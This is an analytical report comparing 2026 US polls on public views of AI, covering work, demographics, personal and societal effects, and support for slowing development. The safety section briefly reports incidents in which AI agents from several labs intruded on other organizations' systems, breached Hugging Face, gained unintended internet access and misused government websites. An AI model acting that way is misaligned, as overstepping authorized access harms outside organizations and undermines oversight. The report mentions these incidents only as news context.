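The most serious difficulty is that too few Americans have jobs for AI's effect at work to explain all the positive overall ratings. In August, 57% of people who rated AI's effect at work were positive, but only about six in ten American adults have a job. If all of those workers and nobody else had given a rating, the 57% would amount to about 34% of all adults. Yet 56% reported a positive overall effect. On these assumptions, about 22% of adults, or two in five of those who were positive overall, must have had some reason other than their own job. If one respondent in ten was unsure about the overall effect and the 56% was calculated without them, the proportion is still about a third.

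The coded shares also shrink when they are converted to shares of all adults. If 34% of adults were positive about AI at work and 54% of those mentioned speed, quality or routine tasks, then about 18% of all adults gave such a reason. Productivity may still be the most common single reason for liking AI, but it can't account for a majority of the country being positive.

People without jobs may also have answered the question about work. A retired teacher, for example, could have been thinking of volunteer work or her children's jobs. Positive work ratings would then be more widespread, but they would no longer measure what AI does for people in their own jobs.

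Surveys of AI use also leave it unclear how many workers have had the chance to benefit. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reported that 47% of US employees told Gallup their organization had integrated AI tools, while one in five didn't know. If a fifth of the workers in the Monitor's sample also answered "I don't know", then 57% of those who gave a rating would be about 46% of all workers. The two figures are compatible only if nearly everyone whose employer has adopted AI is pleased with it, or if many people use chatbots at work on their own.

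The overall score rose by 7 points between August and October while the score for work fell by 1, which doesn't support the idea that work drives the overall score. These changes could be due to chance, however. Just Capital could run a much better test on answers it already has by checking how closely each person's overall rating follows their rating for work, and whether the link holds among people of the same age and education. Until then, productivity is a believable reason for many working people's good opinion of AI, but it remains unproven as an explanation for the general public's opinion.

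### Work, education and income

Just Capital wrote in its September release that worries about the environment, trust and jobs lowered the outlook most among women, people with lower incomes and older adults. In October, it reported that full-time workers, college graduates and people aged 35 to 44 had a positive outlook for the next few years, while retirees, people not employed, those with some college but no degree and those aged 65 and over were net negative.

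These groups overlap heavily, so they aren't seven separate findings. The 73-year-old Texas woman who questioned the need for so many data centers is retired and has some college but no degree. The 37-year-old Texas woman who liked faster customer service works full-time and finished graduate school. Age, education or employment could explain the difference in outlook between such people, and separating their effects would require comparing, for example, working and retired people in their sixties.

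It's unclear why people who started college but didn't finish were more negative than people who never went, whom Just Capital didn't list as net negative. Those who didn't finish may be more likely to hold the clerical jobs that AI threatens, or the difference may be chance, since each group had few respondents.

People in the more pessimistic groups also tend to use AI less. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* found that people with higher education use it more and people of retirement age use it less. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reported on an Ipsos poll of workers for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group. Roughly half of workers with a bachelor's degree, and of those earning $100,000 or more, used AI tools at least a few times a month. Among workers with a high school education or less, and among those earning under $50,000,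 about a quarter or fewer did.

Workers' expectations also rose with income and education. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reported that, in the same poll, 40% of workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. NationofChange reported that nearly half of workers with a degree expected this, compared with about one in five of those with a high school education or less. The poll does not directly contradict the Monitor's high score for work, because Ipsos asked what workers expected, while the Monitor measures what they have experienced so far.

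The simplest explanation is that people who rarely use AI have few benefits of their own to weigh against what they hear about lost jobs and electricity bills. People who dislike AI may also choose not to use it. And a well-paid analyst may like AI partly because she expects to decide how her team uses it, which has more to do with her authority at work than with how often she uses AI.

### Men and women

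In the newsletter announcing the September edition's release, Whittaker reported that 35% of women expected AI to improve their lives, compared with 54% of men. He didn't name the survey. It may have been Just Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* (2026), for which Harris surveyed people aged 18 to 25 on August 24–28. In that survey, 42% expected AI to do more good than harm for them personally.

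The numbers don't fit that survey well. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, 35% and 54% average 44.5%. For the average to be 42%, women would have to make up about 63% of the sample, or 58% with the most favorable rounding. The Monitor is a more likely source, especially given the timing, but the figures could also come from one of Just Capital's several other surveys.

The source of a similar comparison by income is just as unclear. In another newsletter, Just Capital reported that about a third of people with incomes below $50,000 (34%) thought AI would make their lives better, while in the higher brackets the share was between 44% and 48%. The newsletter's main text, about a new online platform for business ideas, cited the survey of young adults, but the figures below it could come from either that survey or one of all adults. Both comparisons are consistent with what Just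 Capital wrote about women and lower-income people in September, but neither belongs in a table with the Monitor's scores.

Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) gives firmer evidence of the difference between the sexes, from a February survey about the next 20 years. According to The Persistent's *AI gender gap narrowing*, about a third of women in Pew's research expected AI to affect them badly and only 17% expected a good effect, while men were almost evenly split. The 17% is half of Whittaker's figure for women, probably in part because Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and also because it is hard to be confident about the next 20 years.

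Women's lower use of AI may be part of the reason. Euronews' *Women are more sceptical of AI than men* (2026) reported that women adopt AI tools at a rate 25% below men's. It also described a Northeastern University study in which men's and women's opinions no longer differed when AI was certain to bring job gains. If that result holds more widely, many women are wary of the risk more than of the technology. The gap between men and women should then be wider on the Monitor's question about the next few years than on its questions about effects so far.

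### The youngest adults

People over 65 were net negative about the future in October, but many young adults are wary of AI too. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Concern was still rising in this age group, whereas most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the two years after Pew first asked in 2021.

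Work is an obvious source of that concern, since many of them are looking for a first job. In Just Capital's survey of people aged 18 to 25, 47% of recent graduates feared that AI would make it harder to get an entry-level job in their field. (Whittaker's newsletter applied the 47% to everyone surveyed.) Among young men, 56% were not concerned, compared with 45% of young women, and Just Capital found that sex made more difference here than field of study. While 65% of respondents thought that knowing how to work with AI tools would matter more to employers in five years, 49% of students and recent graduates said school had not prepared them to use AI.

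The same survey also asked young adults to judge separately how AI would affect them and how it would affect the country, which the Monitor doesn't do. For themselves, 42% expected more good than harm and 27% expected equal amounts, so at most 31% expected more harm and the net score was at least +11. For the country, 32% expected more good and 42% expected more harm, a net score of −10.

The drop of at least 21 points comes from the change of subject, from "me" to "the country", because the same people answered both questions and both were about the future. Among young adults, at least, a change of subject alone can produce a drop nearly as large as the 25-point gap in September between the Monitor's overall score and its score for the next few years.

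## Other polls on AI in people's lives and in society

Older adults also judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on the country. Most pollsters who asked about both in 2026 got more negative answers than the Monitor did, especially about the country.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey in which 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar expectations for AI's effect on the United States over ten years, with 18% positive and 39% negative. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, 9% believed AI does more good than harm and 39% believed it does more harm than good. Among these polls, answers were most negative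 when people were asked about their feelings. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned.

The Quinnipiac University Poll conflicts with the Monitor more directly, because its question was about people's own lives. Interviewers phoned 1,397 adults on March 19–23, about six months before the Monitor's September edition. Of these, 55% expected AI to be mostly harmful in their daily lives, and 34% expected it to be mostly good.

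On October 21, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of adults considered AI bad for society. The figure comes from a poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), for which Ipsos interviewed 2,545 members of its probability panel on October 9–13. In the same poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad for them.

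Two surveys were far more favorable than the rest. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI had a positive overall influence on their lives, and about 4% said it had a negative one. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) described a July poll of registered voters by HarrisX, a different firm from Harris Poll. In that poll, 56% viewed AI favorably and 36% unfavorably.

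YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring about AI in both society and their own lives. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) introduced a monthly index by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, which stood at 41.8 out of 100 in October.

The table groups these polls by subject. Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Positive | Negative | Net score |
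|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Society** | | | | | | |
| Gallup | Spring or summer release | Gallup's probability panel | Does AI do more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts? | 9% | 39% | −30 |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Feb. 17–23 | 5,119, probability panel | Impact "on society over the next 20 years" | 16% | 40% | −24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320, probability panel | Impact on the US "over the next 10 years" | 18% | 39% | −21 |
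| YouGov | Mar. 31–Apr. 2 | 1,099, opt-in panel | What effects "on society will be" | 31% | 46% | −15 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Oct. 9–13 | 2,545, probability panel | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% | 57% | −15 |
| **Own life** | | | | | | |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Mar. 19–23 | 1,397, random phone numbers | Will AI do more good or more harm in day-to-day life? | 34% | 55% | −21 |
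| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Feb. 17–23 | As above | Impact "on you, personally" over 20 years | 23% | 31% | −8 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Oct. 9–13 | As above | Is AI good or bad for you personally? | 50% | 49% | +1 |
| YouGov | Mar. 31–Apr. 2 | As above | What effects "on your own life will be" | 31% | 28% | +3 |
| Monitor, September edition | Sept. 30–Oct. 2 | 1,010, probably opt-in | AI's overall effect so far | | | +37 |
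| MIT Media Lab | 2026 | 1,025 Americans | How AI's "overall influence" has felt | 79% | 4% | +75 |
| **General views** | | | | | | |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488, probability panel | Does more AI "in daily life" make you feel excited or concerned? | 9% | 52% | −43 |
| Berkowitz (Axios–CivicScience) | Oct. 1–26 | Over 7,300, online | Index of six measures | | | 41.8 of 100 |
| Barrab (HarrisX) | July | 2,011 registered voters | View of AI | 56% | 36% | +20 |

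MIT's results page doesn't say whether people who never use AI could take part, but it seems that few did. In Quinnipiac's poll, 27% of adults volunteered that they had never used AI tools, while only 21% of MIT's respondents did not report a positive influence. If 27% of MIT's sample had also never used AI, at least 6% of the sample would have to be people who had never used it but still reported a positive influence. That is possible, but a sample made up mostly of users is a much simpler explanation. The 79% is therefore best read as a result about people who use AI.

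The Axios index combines views on AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and economic growth with support for AI development and for new data centers, so it doesn't measure the same thing as a net score. If CivicScience rescales net scores in the obvious way, by adding 100 and dividing by two, the index's 41.8 corresponds to about −16. Only economic growth scored above zero, at +10. Even quality of life, the component closest to the Monitor's main question, was negative. The growth score and the −30.4 for creating jobs both concern the whole economy, so they don't show what people expect for their own jobs, though Berkowitz interpreted the difference as a gap between what AI will do collectively and what it will do to individuals.

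### One's own life and society

When a poll asks the same people about their own lives and about society, differences in sample or date can't explain a gap between the answers. In the three polls that did this, AI scored higher for people's own lives than for society by 16 points (Pew), 18 points (YouGov) and 16 points (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos). The gaps were similar even though the polls used different scales and different kinds of samples. Balara (2025), in *How do voters feel about AI?*, reported a similar difference from a Fox News poll in which 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society.

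In YouGov's detailed results, 31% expected AI to have positive effects on society, and the same share expected positive effects on their own lives. The negative share was lower for people's own lives (28%) than for society (46%), while more people chose "neither" or weren't sure. Asked how much AI would affect each, 61% answered "a lot" for society but only 19% did for their own lives, and 28% expected little or no effect on themselves. Many of these people seem to expect AI to leave their lives largely unchanged rather than improve them.

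Psychologists have long known that people tend to rate their own prospects above other people's. In 1980, Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 good and bad events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought the good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates and the bad ones less likely, which can't be true of a whole group. In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook offered a different explanation for why people worry more about society than about themselves. They argued that news reports mainly change how serious people think a danger is for society, and have much less effect on how people judge their own risk.

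If Weinstein's explanation applies to AI, people are too optimistic about how it will affect them personally, and Pew's −8 overstates how well they will fare. If Tyler and Cook's applies, people's views about society depend heavily on what the news covers, and the −24 could partly reflect a year of unusually negative news.

A Quinnipiac University poll found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, commented that people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out. That may be so, but most people could be right about both. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

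The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar gap in an October 2025 survey. Almost half of respondents (48.6%) saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. Respondents weren't rating themselves, so self-flattery can't explain the 14-point difference. They may have been thinking of harms to society that most individuals barely notice, such as less trustworthy news or a weaker democracy.

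In Just Capital's own polling, the gap runs the other way for investing, where people were more positive about AI's effect on shareholders in general than on themselves. *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) reports that 72% of the public said in April that companies' use of AI benefits shareholders. In the Monitor's August edition, at most about 40% of those who gave a rating reported a positive effect on themselves as investors. The gap was reversed for workers. Only 32% thought AI benefits workers, while 57% of those who rated its effect on their own work in August were positive.

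Respondents seem to have a fairly definite idea of who gains from AI (owners more than employees), and many seem to see themselves as exceptions. If they simply assumed that they were doing better than everyone else, both comparisons would have favored them. An office worker who is pleased with AI may think she is luckier than most, and she may well be right, since workers with higher incomes and degrees use AI more.

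### Effects so far and effects to come

The Monitor's questions are mainly about the past, while those in several polls with more negative results are about the future. This difference doesn't seem to matter much on the questions about society. The two about what AI does now scored −30 and −15, and the three about the future scored −24, −21 and −15.

The time frame seems to matter more when polls ask about people's own lives. The three questions about the future had scores between −21 and +3, while those about the present or past had scores between +1 and +75. Quinnipiac's −21 is therefore more comparable to the Monitor's +12 for the next few years than to its +37 for effects so far. That comparison narrows the gap from 58 points to 33, but the match is still loose because the Monitor's question about the coming years also covers where AI in general is headed.

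Quinnipiac also asked how much AI affected people's daily lives at the time. "A lot" was the answer of 21%, and "some" of 29%, while 47% said only a little or not at all. At least some of the 55% who expected more harm than good must therefore have thought that AI had little or no effect on their daily lives yet.

The best support for the Monitor's positive result comes from Pew, whose other findings are among the most negative. In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users how using chatbots affected them.

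| Effect on chatbot users | Helps | Hurts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How productive they are | 61% | 9% | +52 |
| How informed they are | 58% | 10% | +48 |
| How creative they are | 43% | 22% | +21 |
| How happy they are | 16% | 9% | +7 |
| Relationships with other people | 13% | 15% | −2 |

Pew recruited these people at random, so the result can't be due to enthusiasts opting in to the panel. They belonged to a sample in which more people had negative expectations of AI than positive ones, both for society and for themselves. The same public can therefore report favorably on AI now and be pessimistic about its future.

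The benefits are narrow, however. Three-quarters of users said chatbots had no effect on their happiness, and only 36% enjoyed using them "a great deal" or "a fair amount", compared with the 61% who felt more productive. These percentages exclude the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it.

Questions about experience don't always get net positive answers either. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, 59% of voters said AI had made their lives somewhat or very different. Of those, 37% called the change mostly negative, 33% mostly positive, and 28% in between. This question probably leads people to think of larger effects than the Monitor's does. Someone who uses a chatbot to write polite emails has benefited from AI but might not say it has changed her life, whereas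 someone who lost clients to AI would. People may therefore report many small benefits in one poll and a few large harms in another, and averaging positive and negative answers doesn't show which are greater overall.

### Concern, favorability and the middle answer

Pew's question about excitement and concern has the worst net score in the table, but people can be concerned about something that helps them, such as a medicine with side effects. When Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, 35% of adults were excited about AI and 80% were concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both, which is more than two in five of those who were excited. YouGov let people choose as many feelings as they liked. "Cautious" was the most common at 54%, while 47% chose "concerned", 31% "curious" and 16% "excited".

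General favorability toward AI is a different measure again, and its results vary widely. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) is the most useful poll for comparison because its fieldwork, on October 1–5, overlapped with the Monitor's September edition. It found 46% favorable and 45% unfavorable, a net score of +1, up from −9 a month earlier. Yet in the same week, according to the Monitor, Americans were quite happy with AI's effects on them.

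A middle answer can also change the impression a poll gives. In Gallup's poll, 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, so quoting only the 9% who said it does more good makes the public seem almost universally hostile. If Gallup had forced the middle group to choose and they had split evenly, 35% would have said more good and 65% more harm, but the net score would still have been −30. Headlines that quote only the positive share therefore exaggerate the differences between polls. Net scores are less affected, provided that people in the middle don't lean strongly one way.

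People with mixed experiences of AI might lean one way in the Monitor because its middle answer means that AI has had no effect, while Pew's means that the effects are equally positive and negative. Someone who likes their AI assistant but is tired of fake videos can choose the middle answer in Pew's survey. In the Monitor, "no effect" would be false, so they have to decide whether the good outweighs the bad. They may well think first of the assistant they use every day, which could lead them to answer positively.

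Pew's data put a limit on how much this could explain. Even on the very generous assumption that everyone who expected equally positive and negative effects on themselves would instead have chosen "somewhat positive", the result would be 50% positive and 31% negative. Leaving out unsure people, as the Monitor does, would raise the net score to about +23, still well below the Monitor's +37. Part of the remaining gap could come from Pew asking about the next 20 years.

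### Who the pollsters asked

YouGov's opt-in sample was more positive about AI than Pew's random sample, by 9 points on society and 11 points on people's own lives. The questions were similar but not identical, since YouGov set no time horizon and its middle answer was "neither positive nor negative". About 10 points is therefore a reasonable guess, though only a guess, at how much an opt-in panel tilts results toward AI.

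Polls of registered voters differ even more. Fox News (2026) reported in April that 54% of 1,001 randomly selected registered voters had an unfavorable view of AI, while HarrisX found 36% in July. HarrisX's result looks unusually favorable. Opinion may have improved between April and July, but Navigator found 51% unfavorable in September.

People who don't use AI view it less favorably, so a survey that leaves them out will get a more favorable result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center broke down expectations for the US by how often people had used or interacted with AI in the past month.

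| Use in the past month | Share of adults | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many times or almost every day | 34% | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Less often | 45% | 14% | 40% | −26 |
| Never | 21% | 9% | 54% | −45 |

Excluding people who had never used AI would raise the net score from −21 to about −15 without any change in people's opinions.

### When the sample changes between waves

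Something similar happened in Just Capital's quarterly survey, which is separate from the Monitor. In the first wave, in fall 2025, 58% of adults expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) reported 66% for January and described the public's optimism as growing. According to a footnote, however, the second wave excluded people who did not use or care about AI, about 28% of the original population.

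Let x be the percentage of those excluded people who would have expected a net positive. The share among everyone would then have been

0.72 × 66% + 0.28 × x

Optimists among the people who weren't excluded make up about 47.5% of the public. If about 37% of the excluded people were also optimistic, the public's optimism was unchanged from the original 58%. If only 20% of them were, it had fallen to about 53%.

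The calculation shows that even the direction of change between the waves is uncertain, although the footnote says to treat the differences as "directional shifts in sentiment, not precise statistical trends". Surveys that covered roughly the same period and included non-users found that opinion got worse. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share who told Quinnipiac that it would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

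Just Capital reported 70% for its third wave, in April 2026, and called the increase since the fall "the most consistent positive trend in the survey". Only 72% of respondents in that wave used AI for personal purposes, which suggests that the sample again included people who don't use it. If so, the rise from 58% to 70% may be real, but the 66% in between comes from a different group and shouldn't be treated as part of the same trend.

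The quarterly survey also affects how far the Monitor's result can be trusted. If 70% of adults expected a net positive for society and the rest a net negative, the net score was +40, while the five society questions in the first table all scored between −30 and −15. Good personal experiences can't directly explain the gap, since the question wasn't about them. Some of it may come from the five-year horizon or from asking people to combine good and bad into a single "net" answer. But Just Capital's surveys with Harris appear to produce unusually favorable results about AI on more than one subject, and the Monitor's +37 could be high for the same reason.

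### The closest comparison

The personal question in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll is a better test of the Monitor than Quinnipiac's question because it asks whether AI is good or bad for people now, while Quinnipiac's concerns the future. Ipsos began interviewing a week after Harris finished the September edition, and that week's news can hardly explain a drop from +37 to +1.

The answer choices might explain a good part of the difference. In the poll, 50% called AI good for them and 49% called it bad, so people whom AI hadn't affected had to pick a side. In the Monitor's August edition, 56% were positive, 21% were negative and 23% presumably saw no effect. If all 23% had called AI "bad" when forced to choose, the split would have been 56% to 44%, or +12. Subtracting another 10 points for the difference between opt-in and random samples would leave +2, close to the +1 Ipsos found.

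This reconciles the two polls only if nobody who sees no effect would call AI good for them, and surely some would. If the 23% had split evenly, the net score would have stayed at +35. The real split is probably somewhere in between, which leaves a difference of perhaps 10 or 20 points that neither the answer choices nor the usual gap between samples explains. "Good for you" may be a broader question than "has affected you positively", because people answering it may also consider what AI might do to them later.

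Strongly negative views were also more common than strongly positive ones in two polls. ABC News reported that 15% called AI extremely bad for them and 3% extremely good. Pew found a smaller gap in people's expectations for themselves, with 12% very negative and 6% very positive. Net scores ignore intensity, so the Monitor's +37 doesn't rule out stronger feelings on the negative side. Just Capital has the data to check this.

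### Two readings of the gap

Just Capital believes that polls about AI in the abstract miss the benefits people get from it. Pew's chatbot results support this, since six in ten chatbot users feel more productive even though Americans expect AI to harm society. The choice of questions can make such benefits hard to see. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's expected effects in 13 areas, including privacy, children's safety online, jobs and the arts, and only medical research had a positive net score (+41). None of the 13 was about saving time or getting everyday tasks done, which are among the benefits Just Capital's respondents mentioned most.

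But a person's own benefit is weak evidence about what AI does to others. Someone who applies for 50 jobs with letters written by a chatbot saves many evenings. If everyone does it, employers have to sort through far more applications, and each applicant may be no better off than before. The applicants could all truthfully report that AI helped them write faster and still be right to think it made hiring worse. AI can also hurt people who never chose to use it, such as an illustrator who loses commissions.

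Concern about AI hasn't fallen so far as more people have used it, which suggests that its critics aren't mostly people who haven't tried it. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, while the share more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. Adults under 30 are among the most frequent chatbot users, yet 48% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. The younger adults were also more likely to expect a negative effect on themselves.

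Among Annenberg's frequent users, who should know AI's benefits best, as many expected it to be bad for the country as expected it to be good. They were far less negative than people who never used AI, but experience may not be the reason, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Following the same people as they start using AI would help separate these explanations. Annenberg could do this well, since most of its summer respondents had also taken part in the spring.

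## Polls on AI safety and the pace of development

People who benefit from AI can still want companies to develop it more slowly, and in September 2026 they had new reasons to. The safety news that autumn was mostly about AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own, such as by running code and visiting websites. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) traced the debate to several incidents in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organizations' systems. By August 26, OpenAI had released its report on one of these incidents, a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

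On September 12 the *Washington Post* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down in his essay *We must pace the frontier*. President Donald Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", but also said the United States could put guardrails in place.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Harris's fieldwork for the Monitor's September edition began on September 30, overlapping with the last two days of the pause. It is unclear how many respondents knew about the pause, since OpenAI's account in *Managing frontier AI risk* dates from November. Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that its models had misused government websites. The September fieldwork had ended a week earlier and October's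 began ten days later, so the disclosure could have affected only the October scores.

In late September, 73% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose, more were concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

### How many people want AI to slow down

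AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% wanted it to be faster. AP-NORC drew its sample from a probability panel and finished polling two days before Harris began the September edition.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In its poll, 43% said US companies should slow down and 12% said they should stop, while 37% favored the current pace and 7% a faster one.

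Hendrix compared these two polls with three others from 2026. The combined share who thought AI was moving too fast, or who wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept. 24–27 | 1,202 adults | What should AI companies do about "powerful AI systems"? | 77% | | |
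| The Economist/YouGov | Oct. 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast or not fast enough? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News | Jan. 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of" AI moving too quickly or too slowly? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | Sept. 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research? | 55% | 68% | 41% |

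The highest and lowest figures come from polls taken about a week apart, and both let people choose between stopping, slowing down, keeping the current pace and going faster. Quinnipiac's options were to stop or slow development of powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS gave no reason or end point for slowing down. In Quinnipiac's poll 30% chose "stop", compared with only 12% in CBS's, so many people who wouldn't stop AI research outright would apparently hold back a powerful system until someone had checked it.

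Wording probably explains only part of the 22-point difference. Quinnipiac polls by phone, while CBS used YouGov's online panel, and YouGov's respondents were about 10 points more favorable to AI than Pew's random sample on roughly similar questions. If the same tilt applies here, wording accounts for perhaps a dozen points.

Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also different from wanting companies to slow down. YouGov ran two of the five polls. In one, 71% chose "too quickly", and in the other, 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop. The samples differ somewhat because one covers only registered voters. But some people probably think the pace is too fast and still don't want US companies to slow down, perhaps because they expect foreign companies to carry on.

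### What happens when slowing down has a price

None of the five questions mentions a downside. Fox News did mention a competitor in an earlier poll, from December 2025, when 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But Fox News didn't include the risk of the United States falling behind in the careful option, so voters could choose it and still hope to stay ahead.

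Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% of respondents to a September 2026 Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind China to reduce that risk. It is odd to accept a possible end of humanity for the sake of a lead over China. Some respondents may have thought the danger very unlikely, since "a real possibility" could mean one chance in a hundred. Others may have thought that slowing down in one country would not remove the danger.

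Support is higher when a question makes safety the condition for going ahead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development. Quinnipiac found even higher support, 86%, for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." That wording includes only a mild drawback and doesn't mention China.

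Broadly, a majority of respondents in these polls would like AI development to go more slowly, and a larger majority wants companies to meet safety standards. Support for slowing down drops to around half when people are told that their country may fall behind.

### Where the parties differ

In the September and October polls, Democrats were 22 to 27 points more likely than Republicans to want a slower pace or think AI was moving too fast. The gap was 10 points in the January poll. Trump's rejection of a slowdown may have made the subject more partisan. Hendrix cited a *Washington Post* report that Democrats had "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation during the midterm campaign.

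If the gap widened, Democrats account for most of the change, though the polls' different wordings make it hard to be sure. The Democratic figure was 64% in January and between 68% and 82% in the autumn, while the Republican figure was 54% in both the January poll and AP-NORC's September poll. The CBS poll was the only one in which fewer than half of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, and it also had the lowest figures overall.

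Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but Republicans cared more about competing with other countries and Democrats more about the environment.

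The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) described partisan differences as "negligible" in a June poll that asked voters about safety standards and shutting down powerful systems. The institute wants stronger regulation, but AP-NORC's result was similar. Trump opposed a slowdown but said he wanted guardrails, and a Republican can hold both views.

### Just Capital's survey on a pause

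Just Capital had asked about the pace of AI before Amodei's essay appeared. It surveyed 1,000 adults on August 18, the day after Harris finished the Monitor's first edition. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72% supported a pause or slowdown to allow more careful checks of each new model, half of them strongly and half somewhat.

Support was higher among people who used AI more often. It was 78% among both daily users and those who used it a few times a week, about 71% among those who used it a few times a month or less, and about 59% among those who rarely or never used it. Opposition varied much less, from about 15% among the most frequent users to about 20% among the least frequent. Uncertainty varied more than opposition, with about a fifth of those who rarely or never used AI saying they weren't sure.

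Excluding unsure respondents, as the Monitor does, would put support at about 83% among daily users and 75% among people who rarely or never use AI, a gap of about 8 points. Much of the original 19-point gap therefore exists because daily users are less likely to be unsure.

The people who supported a pause mostly wanted companies to use it for practical matters.

| What supporters most wanted addressed | Share of supporters |
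|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 21% |
| AI safety, loss of control or AI causing harm | 20% |
| Accuracy and reliability | 16% |
| Job loss and economic displacement | 10% |
| Society relying too much on AI | 10% |
| No specific concern | 23% |

Although 72% of adults supported a pause, only about 14% of all adults both supported one and named safety or loss of control as the thing they most wanted addressed. About 15% supported a pause and named privacy and security, and a further 17% supported one without naming any particular concern. Fear of losing control of AI is therefore a poor summary of why Americans want a pause, although people who put privacy first may fear that too.

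Just Capital also found that 55% of adults said a pause would increase their trust in AI models and 51% said it would increase their trust in AI companies, though most of these people said only "a little". The gap was wider among daily users, 72% of whom said they would trust the models more and 54% the companies. Even among opponents of a pause, 31% said it would make them trust the companies more.

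Among people who said a pause would make no difference to their trust, 43% said this was because they would still distrust AI, and 23% because they already trusted it. Companies give doubters little information to judge by. Just Capital reviewed 1,002 large US companies for the same report and found that only 10% had a published policy on preventing harm from AI, while 14% committed to human oversight.

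### Safety, competitiveness and China

In Just Capital's fourth quarterly survey, the public was more concerned about safety and security than about US competitiveness. The survey ran July 20–27, 2026, and covered 1,000 adults, 128 institutional investors and 104 corporate executives. All three groups put safety first, but the ranking doesn't show how large the difference was or what people would give up for safety.

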